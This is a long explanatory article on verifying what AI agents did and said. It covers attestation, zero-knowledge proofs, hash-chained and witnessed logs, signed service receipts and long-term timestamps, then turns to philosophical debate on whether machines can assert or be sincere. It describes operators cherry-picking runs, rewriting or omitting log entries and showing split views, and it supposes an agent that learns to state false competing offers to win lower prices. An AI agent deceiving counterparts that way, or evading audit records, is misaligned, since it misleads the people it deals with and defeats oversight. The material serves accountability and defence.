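VET shows that the declared agent produced an output, but the host chooses which outputs to submit. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of recommending the supplier that pays the host a commission. The host can run it 20 times and submit only a run that recommends that supplier. The chance of getting at least one such run is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and its proof is genuine.

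The host can also delay an output until a convenient time, or resubmit an old proof, because VET has no protection against replay. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers. They authenticate an agent's outputs, but note that this does not make the agent fully independent of its host. If someone other than the host kept a record of every run, it would expose selective reporting.

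### Assumptions and costs compared

The methods support different statements, so the one with the lowest overhead cannot necessarily replace the others. Grigor and colleagues estimated the overheads below for hardware and cryptographic proofs, and measured those for the TEE proxy and notarised sessions.

| Method | What it can show | What has to hold | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
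| Remote attestation of a local model | Which software and weights a machine loaded | The chip is sound, its maker is honest, and nobody has tampered with the machine | 1 to 1.3× |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with a known digest computed this output | The cryptography is sound | 100 to 10,000× |
| Statistical test | A service's answers resemble the stated model's | The reference copy is genuine, and the host can't recognise the tests | No delay per answer, but extra test requests |
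| TEE proxy | What a server sent | The TEE is sound, and the server is honest | 1 to 1.2× |
| Notarised session | What a server sent | The notary and the server are honest | 1.2 to 1.8× at first, 1.9 to 7.9× by the 32nd message |

A zero-knowledge proof requires the fewest assumptions, but it costs at least 50 times as much as a notarised first message, so nobody will pay for one on most orders of flour. The choice between hardware attestation and notarised sessions depends mainly on where the model runs. If the host runs an open model on its own machine, attestation is the natural method, because there is no outside server whose answers a notary could record. If a company offers its model only over the internet, a notarised session works without that company's help.

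### What the bakery can prove

Suppose the bakery's agent fetches the price pages of three flour suppliers and sends them to a model, which replies that the first is the cheapest. The host notarises all four sessions. Anyone with the proofs and the agent's AID can confirm that three particular websites sent those pages and that the request to the model contained them. They can also confirm that the model company's server gave that reply under the name of the declared model. "I compared three suppliers" now has much better support than the agent's own word, at a cost of a few seconds. (The pages would have to be small, since an ordinary shop page can exceed the notary's limit.)

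The proofs do not show that the comparison was sound. Suppose the first supplier charges 35 euros for a 25 kg sack and the second charges 50 euros for a 40 kg sack. The second is cheaper per kilogram, at 1.25 euros against 1.40. If the model compared only the prices per sack, it would choose the first, and every proof would still be valid. A better model might make fewer such mistakes, but proving which model answered doesn't show whether this answer is correct.

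The proofs don't show that the pages were accurate, either. A supplier's website might leave out delivery charges, advertise flour that is out of stock, or show automated visitors a different price from the one people see. The proofs also don't show how the agent chose the three suppliers, or whether the host fetched ten pages and kept the three that suited it.

The bakery could make part of the comparison easier to check by having the model only extract the price and weight from each page. An ordinary program could then divide price by weight and pick the lowest result. The owner could repeat that calculation instantly, and even a zero-knowledge proof of it would take little computation because the program is tiny. To check the model's part, the owner would only need to compare six numbers with the three pages.

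## How logs and independent witnesses fix a record of what an agent did

A host with a genuine proof for every run of an agent can still hand over only the runs that suit it. Detecting the omission requires a record of everything the agent did. Often the only such record is the operator's own log, which the operator may have a reason to change.

Suppose a hosting company operates the bakery's agent. Its log for one purchase has four entries:

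- e₁: 2 June, asked three suppliers for the price of twelve sacks
- e₂: 2 June, received quotes of 420, 405 and 460 euros
- e₃: 3 June, ordered from the first supplier for 420 euros
- e₄: 5 June, received the supplier's delivery notice

In July the owner asks why the agent didn't take the cheapest offer. The operator could change e₂ so that the second quote reads 445 euros, leave e₂ out, or add an entry backdated to 1 June in which the owner asks for the first supplier by name.

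Many companies copy their logs to secure central storage, but this protects only what arrives there. *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, an article in the newsletter The Unattested Agent, compares an operator's log to a company auditing its own books. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark of agents' records, tests how far such a log can be trusted. In all sixteen agent frameworks it examined, only the harness (the software that drives the model) wrote the record. AI models and a panel of people who read these records could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to them.

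### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes the digest of each entry depend on all the entries before it. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings, the four entries give

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃), h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄)

If the operator changes 405 to 445 in e₂, then h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change. This exposes the edit only if someone else already holds the original h₄, because the operator has all the entries and can recompute the whole chain and present the result as the original. An owner who had received h₄ by email on 5 June would notice that the two values differ. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which a hash chain over a harness's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

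Checking one early entry in a chain means recomputing every digest after it, which is slow for a log with millions of entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs:

a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)

p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d)

R₄ = H(p ‖ q)

The last digest, R₄, is the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and engineers call this signed statement a checkpoint.

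A proof of inclusion shows that a particular entry is in the log behind a particular checkpoint. To prove that e₃ is there, the operator gives the supplier d and p. The supplier hashes its own copy of e₃ to get c, computes q = H(c ‖ d) and then H(p ‖ q), and compares the result with R₄. Two digests are enough for four entries, and twenty are enough for a million. The supplier learns nothing about the bakery's other entries except their digests.

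A proof of consistency shows that a later log still contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the owner kept the root from 3 June, when the log had three entries: R₃ = H(p ‖ c). To link it to R₄, the operator supplies p, c and d. The owner checks that

H(p ‖ c) = R₃ and H(p ‖ H(c ‖ d)) = R₄

If the operator had changed e₂ in the meantime, the new tree would need a different p, which would no longer produce R₃. To pass both checks, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same digest, and a sound hash function makes that infeasible.

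Consistency also limits backdating. If the operator adds an entry in July and dates it 1 June, the entry can only go in fifth place, after a checkpoint that the owner has held since 5 June. The owner can see that it was added late, whatever its date.

### One log with two histories

An operator can get around these safeguards by keeping two logs, which engineers call a split view. It shows the owner a tree in which the second quote was 445 euros and shows an auditor another in which it was 405. Each tree has a signed root, and every proof within it is valid. The owner and the auditor would discover the split if they compared roots, but they may not know of each other, and an attacker who controls the owner's internet connection could block the comparison.

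Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed that independent servers countersign each new statement before anyone relies on it. For a log, this works as follows:

1. The log sends each witness its new checkpoint and a proof of consistency with the last checkpoint that this witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof. If it is correct, the witness stores the new checkpoint and countersigns it.
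3. The log attaches the countersignatures to the checkpoint.
4. The owner's software accepts the checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed.

The owner's software doesn't need to contact the witnesses, because their signatures arrive with the checkpoint. An attacker who has stolen the log's key must therefore also either control many witnesses or show them the false history.

Syta and colleagues combined the countersignatures into one signature of about 100 bytes. In their tests, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds. They also added cosigning to existing software for logging website certificates by changing 315 lines of code.

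Certificate logs are the best-known public logs. Under Certificate Transparency, anyone can search them for certificates issued in a website's name, so the site's owner can find one that it never requested. Independent companies run some of these logs, and IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a production log called Gouda that the company started in July 2025. Browsers that use Certificate Transparency rely on a log's signed promise to include a certificate. Filippo Valsorda, who designed the software behind Gouda, writes that clients of newer logs check a proof of inclusion and are better protected against split views, in which a log shows different records to different clients. His example of a production log is the Go Checksum Database, in which Google records the name, version and hash of published packages for the Go programming language.

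Networks of witnesses are at an earlier stage. A common specification, *tlog cosignature*, defines a countersignature as a witness's statement that it has verified a checkpoint's consistency. In April 2026 transparency.dev, a site for Google's work on such logs, published a list of witnesses for testing and said its production list was still in preparation. An agent operator who wants witnesses today can choose from about ten rather than 8,000, so it matters how many must sign.

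### How many witnesses would have to cheat

Suppose there are n witnesses and the owner's software requires signatures from k of them. Let A be the set of witnesses that signed one history and B the set that signed a conflicting one. Each set has at least k members, and together they cannot have more than n. Therefore

|A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B| ≥ 2k − n

An honest witness signs only one consistent history, so any witness that signs two conflicting histories has cheated or lost control of its key. With n = 10 witnesses and k = 7 signatures required for each history, a split view needs at least 2 × 7 − 10 = 4 such witnesses.

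| Signatures required, out of 10 | Witnesses that must sign both histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a log has ten witnesses and requires only five signatures, the operator could show one history to five honest witnesses and a different history to the other five. Requiring all ten signatures protects best against cheating, but then a single broken server stops the log. Seven is a sensible compromise because three dishonest witnesses can neither help the operator get two histories signed nor stop the log by refusing to sign. This matches the general rule cited by Syta and colleagues that a system needs 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f dishonest ones.

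The calculation assumes that everyone uses the same ten witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a signature-logging project, explains that if the person relying on an entry and the person monitoring the log trust entirely different witnesses, the log's operator can show each group of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing, even if every witness is honest. And if one company runs four of the ten witnesses, that company's dishonesty is enough to split the log.

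The witnesses see only the record, so all ten will countersign a log that contained a false quote from the start. Logs of firmware, the software built into devices, therefore need separate monitors to check whether the entries are legitimate, as transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains. Syta and colleagues expect witnesses to catch simple errors, such as a timestamp far from the current time. Beyond that, the main benefit is that a false entry stays visible to the owner, the supplier or an auditor, who can later compare it with other evidence.

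### The supplier's receipt

The best check on an agent's log is a record from someone who observed the event. When the agent orders flour, the supplier's computer receives the order, so the supplier can sign a receipt: "On 3 June we received an order for twelve sacks at 420 euros under this grant." A tool the agent calls, such as a price service, can sign a record of the request and its response. A scale on the bakery's loading dock could sign a statement that 300 kilograms arrived.

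A record is good evidence of an event if it is much more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. An operator that wants to pretend its agent placed an order can write the log entry whether or not the order happened, so the entry barely changes the odds. Suppose the supplier issues receipts for 95% of real orders and for 0.1% of claimed orders that never happened. A receipt then multiplies the odds that the order was real by 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. The operator can't produce the receipt alone because it doesn't have the supplier's key.

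The supplier's interests matter too. A supplier that signs "we received 420 euros" gives up the chance to demand the money again, so it has little reason to sign falsely. It has more reason to sign "we delivered twelve sacks" falsely, because it gets paid for saying so. For delivery, a receipt from the bakery or a reading from the scale is better evidence, although the scale confirms only the weight of the sacks, not their contents. A sensor's signature also needs supporting hardware evidence, because the sensor's owner may have altered the device.

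Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, turns the idea into a protocol called Sello:

1. The bakery's agent presents an access token when it orders. The token's issuer has signed it, and it contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The supplier checks the token, handles the order, and writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and digests of the order and the reply.
3. The supplier encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the encrypted version with its own key, and sends it to a public log with witnesses.
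4. The owner searches the log for a digest of the token, checks the signatures and proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

The agent's operator can't redirect the receipts to itself, because replacing the encryption key would invalidate the issuer's signature on the token. It also can't forge a receipt unless it steals a service's key. In case of theft, the owner rejects any receipt that entered the log after the service revoked the key. Figuera uses the time recorded in the log because a thief could write any date into the receipt itself.

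Receipts take little computation. On a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one, not counting the time to send it to a real log. A receipt is 467 bytes, however large the order. Getting suppliers to do this work is harder, because it benefits someone else's customer. Figuera says that adoption in 2026 is zero and that services have no inherent reason to issue receipts. The flour supplier may have a reason, since a countersigned record of the order would help it collect an unpaid bill.

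### Proposed formats for agents' records

Several other projects issue signed receipts for agents' actions, and they differ mostly in who holds the signing key. The table follows Figuera's survey.

| Project | Who signs | Public log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The platform that runs the agent | No |
| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs beside the agent | No |
| AgentROA | A gateway under the operator's control | Yes |
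| Signet | Both sides, with the called server using its own key | No |
| Sello | The called service | Yes |

In the first three, a dishonest operator can sign whatever it likes. Figuera designed Sello and compares the projects on the four properties that Sello has, so Sello scores best. Figuera also gives Signet no credit for signing by the called service, although Figuera's description of Signet includes it.

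*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, calls for records from everyone involved. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To get a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

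They propose four types of record:

- Interaction records contain the user's instructions and approvals.
- Action records describe what happened at the point where an action took effect.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and within what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show how permissions changed over time.

A shared identifier links all the records of one job. When an agent calls a service, the service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports having sent. Zagarella's proposal would add an optional field that refers to the verified person behind the job.

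These formats are far from being standards. In May, Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session on the subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the request was marked "declined" on 6 July. In a more modest draft submitted to the IETF (2026) in August, operators keep their own logs and send the checkpoints to outside witnesses, which store or countersign them. That would stop the operator from rewriting the quotes in July, though it could still have recorded them falsely in June.

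Genuine records can also mislead if someone combines them wrongly. An operator could support its agent's claim about June prices with a real page from January and a real log of a different run. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim to the exact passage cited for it, the version of the source, and the steps that led to the claim. Its check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to substitute a part from elsewhere. The check tests whether the parts belong together, not whether the passage supports the claim.

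### Entries that nobody made

Hashing and signing a log cannot reveal an order that the operator never logged. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent placed three orders, all with the owner's permission, and the log lists all three. In the other, it also placed a fourth order without permission and did not log it. The log is the same in both, so a checker who reads only the log must reach the same verdict and can never safely conclude that every order had permission. Witnesses don't change this, because the unlogged order alters neither the entries nor the checkpoints.

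The remedy is a second record, kept by someone outside the operator's control whom every action has to go through. In an illustrative example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. For the bakery, the bank could keep this second record. The owner would compare the bank statement with the agent's log. A payment missing from the log suggests an omission, while a log entry without a payment suggests an unpaid bill or an invented order. However, the bank has no record of orders on credit until somebody pays.

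A mismatch still needs explaining. In the email example, a person might have sent the fourth message from the same account, so Zhao and colleagues don't reach a verdict on it until another record identifies the sender. Their proof also assumes the second record is accurate. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or against collusion among everyone involved.

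Receipts can also miss actions. If the agent's operator persuades a supplier not to issue a receipt, or the agent acts without calling any service that issues them, the owner sees nothing. The log's operator can also withhold receipts. If the owner requests every receipt under a token and gets only ten of twenty, those ten will still pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, using several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, but the current version of Sello requires none of these.

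An operator can make later omissions easier to spot by committing in advance to what the record will contain. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) does this for tests of AI agents. In a trial on 30 transactions, it could distinguish complete evidence from a record missing its ending and from one whose private contents were unavailable. For orders, plain numbering exposes some omissions. If the supplier has receipts for orders 80 and 82 but not 81, someone has to explain the gap. But numbering can't show that the last order is missing unless the operator also regularly signs a statement of how many orders there have been.

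The law does not yet settle who should keep the second record. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Zhao and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify which records would resolve a particular claim or who should write them.

### What the records reveal

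A full record of an agent's work reveals a lot about the person the agent works for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and even the plans an agent rejected. Such a log would help an investigator, but the bakery's would also contain its prices, its debts and changes of supplier it had only considered. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends recording no more than an audit needs and giving each reader a different view, so that a person affected by one action sees only the entries about that action.

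Operators need to be careful what they put in a public log because nobody can quietly delete an entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz want formats that let an operator publish only a digest and keep the content elsewhere. A competitor could guess a short message from its digest, as with a passport number, so the operator should add a long random number before hashing. If the operator later deletes both the message and the number, the digest left in the log reveals practically nothing.

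Timing and identifiers still leak information. With Sello, anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. A competitor could work out how often the bakery orders flour without reading the orders. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, much as a personhood credential gives its holder a different pseudonym at each site. The auditor would then need a protected way to link the identifiers again.

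### Keeping old signatures useful

A dispute over a large contract may arise years after the order, when the signature algorithm is no longer secure. If someone in 2032 can forge signatures made with a 2026 algorithm, they can write a new grant, date it June 2026, and produce a signature that verifies. Genuine grants from 2026 will still verify, so verification will no longer distinguish them from forgeries.

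The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make this more urgent. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies' joint statement doesn't name the algorithms or give exact dates of discovery, so people who hold old records can't tell which signatures are at risk or how long they have to act. Both companies are moving their own systems to NIST's post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies urged others to speed up too.

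New signatures need post-quantum algorithms, and the *tlog checkpoint* specification already recommends one, ML-DSA-44, for signing a log's state. Sello still uses Ed25519, which is part of an older NIST standard from 2023.

Old signatures need a timestamp made before anyone can forge them. A timestamping service receives a digest and signs it together with the current time. When its own algorithm begins to look weak, a second service timestamps everything again with a stronger one:

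T₁ = Sign(key₁, H(order ‖ signature) ‖ "3 June 2026")

T₂ = Sign(key₂, H′(order ‖ signature ‖ T₁) ‖ "1 March 2027")

Here H′ is a hash function that people still trust at the later date. In 2035, a judge's expert could reason backwards from T₂. T₂ is still secure, so the order, its signature and T₁ all existed on 1 March 2027. Nobody could forge T₁ then, so the order and its signature existed on 3 June 2026. Nobody could forge the agent's signature on that date, so someone with the agent's key made it. If either renewal comes too late, the argument fails at that step.

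The second timestamp has to cover the original order as well as its old digest. If the hash function H becomes so weak that someone can find a different order with the same digest, a new signature on the old digest alone would be valid for both. The bakery therefore has to keep the original documents.

Asking the original signers to sign again is less reliable, because an owner who now disputes the order has a strong reason to refuse, and the agent's key may have disappeared with the agent. A timestamping service doesn't need the signers' cooperation, but Syta and colleagues point out that a thief with the service's key could backdate any document. Witnesses that countersign the timestamps can limit how far back the thief can date a document.

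Renewal takes little work if the records are in a Merkle tree, since one timestamp on the root covers a million of them. It will probably have to happen more than once, because newer algorithms can also turn out to be weak. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though HAWK was not in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the ability to change algorithms has become the real measure of readiness.

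Timestamps can preserve a receipt as evidence, but they don't keep its contents secret. Sello puts encrypted receipts in a public log, where anyone can copy them. If someone breaks the encryption ten years later, they can read any copies they kept, even if the originals have been encrypted again. This hardly matters for an order of flour, but an agent that handles medical records would be safer publishing only digests.

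## Whether a machine can mean what it asserts

Signatures, logs and timestamps can show that the bakery's agent sent "Yours is the cheapest" on 3 June and that nobody has altered it since, but not that anyone meant it. The bakery's owner never saw the sentence, and philosophers disagree about whether software can mean anything. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

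The answer matters in practice to the supplier. If an agent's word doesn't give a reason to believe something the way a person's word does, the supplier needs another reason, such as the agent's track record or a promise by its owner.

### Truth, rightness and sincerity

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle listed what a proper assertion requires. The speaker must have grounds for the claim, and it must not be obvious that the hearer already knows it. The speaker must also believe the claim, which Searle called the sincerity condition, and the words must count as a commitment to its truth. A liar breaks the sincerity condition but still makes an assertion, because anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it. This is why "Yours is the cheapest, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true.

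Philosophers call this oddity Moore's paradox. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of the paradox in language models, distinguishes assertion from acts such as reading aloud, in which the speaker must say what is printed but need not believe it. An agent that copies "35 euros per sack" from a website into a message may only be reading aloud.

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas argued that a person who speaks to reach an understanding makes three claims at once, and that the hearer can reject any of them. The flour supplier could dispute the truth of the agent's message ("The mill in the next town charges less"), its rightness ("A program shouldn't order on credit in someone else's name") or its sincerity ("You write that to every supplier").

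| Claim | What a formal check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The supplier's price is the lowest of three recorded quotes | Whether the quotes are genuine, and whether anyone else charges less |
| Rightness | The owner's grant permits this order | Whether the two sides are dealing fairly with each other |
| Sincerity | Nothing directly | Whether the agent believes anything, and whether its words match |

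Habermas held that speakers can use arguments to defend the truth and rightness of what they say, but can show their sincerity only by how they later behave. Measurements of how often agents' reports match their actions provide some of this behavioral evidence.

A more direct check on sincerity may be possible. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes experiments by Marks and Tegmark on two of Meta's LLaMA models, in which parts of the models' internal activity tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. In principle, a checker could compare a reading of this activity with what the model writes, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the reading came from a particular model. But the proof wouldn't show that the reading measures belief. That would need a separate argument,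 and Williams and Bayne call such states only "somewhat belief-like".

### Why a person's word is a reason to believe

On the evidential view, which goes back to David Hume, a statement is evidence in the same way as a barometer reading. The hearer should believe it to the extent that speakers of this kind tend to be right about this subject.

Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), objected that this overlooks how telling differs from ordinary evidence. A footprint loses its value as evidence if a detective learns that someone left it to make him believe something. A speaker also makes a statement to get someone to believe something, but knowing this doesn't ruin the statement's value. Moran argued that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it. His account is a version of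 the assurance view, as is Edward Hinchman's in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), which treats telling as an invitation to trust the speaker.

The two views lead to different conclusions about a reliable machine. Suppose the agent is right 98% of the time about whether a given supplier is the cheapest, and a human buyer is right 90% of the time. With three suppliers, the flour supplier starts with a one-in-three chance of being the cheapest, or odds of 1 to 2. A "yes" from the agent multiplies those odds by 98/2, or 49, making the claim 96% likely. A "yes" from the human buyer multiplies them by 90/10, or 9, making it 82% likely. On the evidential view, the agent is therefore the better source.

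An assurance theorist can accept every number in that calculation. The supplier may use the agent's output as evidence, like a barometer reading, but only the human buyer has given the supplier their word. A buyer who carelessly makes a false claim has let the supplier down and owes an explanation. If the agent is wrong, the supplier has relied on a source that was wrong this time, and nobody has let the supplier down unless a person gave an assurance on the agent's behalf.

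Evidentialists have a good reply, which is that an eavesdropper can learn from testimony too. A rival miller who overhears the human buyer learns as much about prices as the supplier does, although the buyer promised him nothing. Evidentialists can also explain part of the value of an assurance, since people who must answer for their mistakes tend to be more careful, which makes their word better evidence. They struggle more to explain why the supplier, but not the eavesdropper, has a right to complain to the buyer. That right may be worth little to someone buying flour, but it can be worth the price of the shipment to a supplier who ships before payment.

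### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot give testimony at all. They build on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, and their argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper must also accept that it conducts electricity, must deny that it is made of aluminium, and must be ready to give reasons.
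2. The commitment extends to action. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child has not understood what the sentence commits a speaker to.
3. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such commitments.
4. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible.
5. Machines therefore cannot assert anything, and their outputs alone give no reason for belief or action.

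Sparrow and Flenady accept that people can still learn things from an agent. They compare AI to Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener who knows the parrot's habits can conclude that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the listener is responsible for that conclusion. A supplier who has followed an agent's price comparisons for a year can rely on them in the same way. But the supplier can't treat the agent's sentence as a judgement that the agent will answer for.

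The argument depends mainly on its fourth step. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by claiming that remorse and punishment make sense only for beings with expressive faces and bodies, because otherwise nobody could distinguish real remorse from an imitation. They admit that this defense is controversial and say that readers need only accept the step itself, which most writers on the subject do.

The second step, however, has become less useful against machines. Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT could report that a red thing isn't green but couldn't stop at a red light. But agents act on what they write. An agent that reports one mill is closed can order from another, which is the kind of practical conclusion the two-year-old failed to draw. The argument now depends almost entirely on whether anyone can hold the agent responsible.

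### Whether the speaker has something to lose

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) makes that responsibility more specific by setting two requirements for making assertions. First, the speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are. A model trained only to predict text fails this requirement, but one further trained to give correct answers may meet it. Second, the people the speaker deals with must be able to impose sanctions on it.

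A sanction here is mainly a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne explain, it has three conditions: others track the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn defend the third condition by imagining a thermometer with a complaint button that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Its users track its accuracy and it responds to them, yet it seems wrong to say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before a loss of credibility could be bad for it.

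If the bakery's agent gives a false price, the supplier may stop believing the agent, and the operator may correct it. But the bakery bears the loss when it gets worse terms on its next order. On this account, the agent fails the second requirement because it has no interests of its own, even if it changes its behaviour after every complaint.

Williams and Bayne think the question of whether chatbots make assertions shouldn't get a yes-or-no answer. They compare chatbots to a toddler who replies "zoo!" when asked about their day. The toddler only partly understands the words and other people's minds, and doesn't suffer much from losing credibility, but is plainly on the way to making assertions. They call such replies proto-assertions. They point out that chatbots can defend what they have written, explain it, and retract it when shown it is wrong. This comparison fits the behaviour of current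 systems better than a flat denial that they can assert anything. It helps the supplier less, because a proto-asserter still can't compensate anyone for a false claim.

Cappelen and Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) and suggest that the definition of assertion is modelled too closely on people. Philosophers have defined assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments it brings. Cappelen and Dever expect that a sufficiently abstract version of the concept would also fit machines. One candidate defines assertion as an act whose role is to give the hearer as much knowledge as possible. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not worked out such a theory or shown that it is better than the existing ones. A definition without commitments also has a practical drawback, because it would let the agent assert that flour is cheap without giving the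 supplier any of the protection that an assertion normally brings.

### An argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, grants for the sake of argument that language models may have knowledge of the world and looks for what they lack in morality. The argument draws on Paul Grice's theory that conversation is a cooperative activity:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
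2. When people work together and one shows the other this respect, the other ought to return it. Otherwise they are taking a benefit without doing their share.
3. Nobody owes such respect to today's language models. Someone who walks off while another person is in mid-sentence owes an apology, but someone who closes a chatbot's window in mid-answer does not.
4. Today's models therefore lack discursive respect and cannot be cooperative speakers.
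5. To assert something, a speaker needs the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when conversation goes well, which requires the ability to cooperate.
6. Today's models therefore cannot make assertions.

Liars do not refute the fifth step, because they can cooperate and are exploiting the appearance of cooperating. Almotahari also does not think it matters that many people feel they should be polite to chatbots, since gamers may feel uneasy about hurting a virtual dog without believing it is real.

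The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker. Almotahari accepts that an adult can respect a small child's aims in a conversation without the child owing anything in return, because the adult acts as a caretaker and makes most of the effort. A capable model that helps a confused customer might be in the adult's position. If so, the customer's freedom to close the window would not show that the model ignores the customer's aims, and might show only that rudeness can't harm the model. Almotahari says that exchanges with small children aren't full conversations, since adults don't expect the usual hints and implications in what a child says. But customers do expect them from a chatbot. If a customer asks where to order today and an agent replies "The first mill is closed on Mondays," the customer takes it to mean that today is Monday and the first mill is no use.

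### The thermometer objection

One objection to all of these accounts is that a source can inform people without being sincere. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, although it believes nothing, respects nobody and has nothing to lose. If an agent is equally reliable, it seems pointless to ask whether it means what it writes. The philosopher Ernest Sosa went further and argued that knowledge from testimony is itself a kind of knowledge from instruments, because in both cases people rely on a source that regularly indicates the truth.

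Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, argue that no instrument is reliable by itself. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, so scientists had to adjust them to match. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which people recalibrate when they drift apart. A thermometer deserves trust because people have calibrated it and continue to do so. Before trusting the agent's price comparisons, the supplier would have to ask who has checked them and against what.

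Sanford Goldberg, whom Freiman and Miller discuss, distinguishes relying on an instrument from relying on a speaker by the assurance each gives the user. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C, the manufacturer has vouched for the thermometer in general, but nobody has vouched for that reading. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she has vouched for that particular claim. Freiman and Miller reply that people often pass on messages without vouching for them. A constable on patrol asks how his wife is, and a paperboy, a woman on a balcony and a neighbour relay her answer, "I'm fine". Each of the three guarantees only that they have repeated the message accurately, not that she is well.

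Almotahari would accept that a reliable machine gives people knowledge, but compares such a machine to a clock, which is an indicator and not an informant. People can learn the time from a clock, but the clock doesn't tell them anything in the sense that a person does.

A more important difference between an agent and a thermometer is that an agent may choose its statements for their effect on the reader. Suppose the agent writes "Another mill has offered me 405 euros" because sentences like that have led to lower prices before. Its record on statements that had no effect on the price would be a poor guide to whether this one is true. The kind of record we use to judge an instrument is therefore least informative when a speaker gains by misleading, which is when sincerity matters most.

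People already design machines to mislead. Freiman and Miller report that the number in an announcement such as "your call is third in line" may be one the designers chose to keep callers waiting, and that car makers set speedometers to overstate speed. The philosopher Philip Nickel argues that such speech is insincere, because a designer knows that the machine should report the truth and deliberately makes it do something else. His argument covers cases where a person chose the deception, but if the agent picked up the trick about the other mill during training, perhaps no designer intended it.

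### Quasi-testimony and AI-testimony

Freiman and Miller propose a category between instruments and people. A machine's words are quasi-testimony in a particular setting if its designers built it so that people experience the words much as they would a person's testimony, and so that the words conform to a standard borrowed from human testimony or sufficiently similar to it. An automated airport announcement qualifies because passengers hear it as they would an employee's and it should meet the same standard of accuracy.

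In Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, a related category covers words that AI composes. It has three conditions:

- The output states a claim, or allows someone to infer one.
- AI generated the claim and software delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- The recipient experiences it much as they would a human's testimony.

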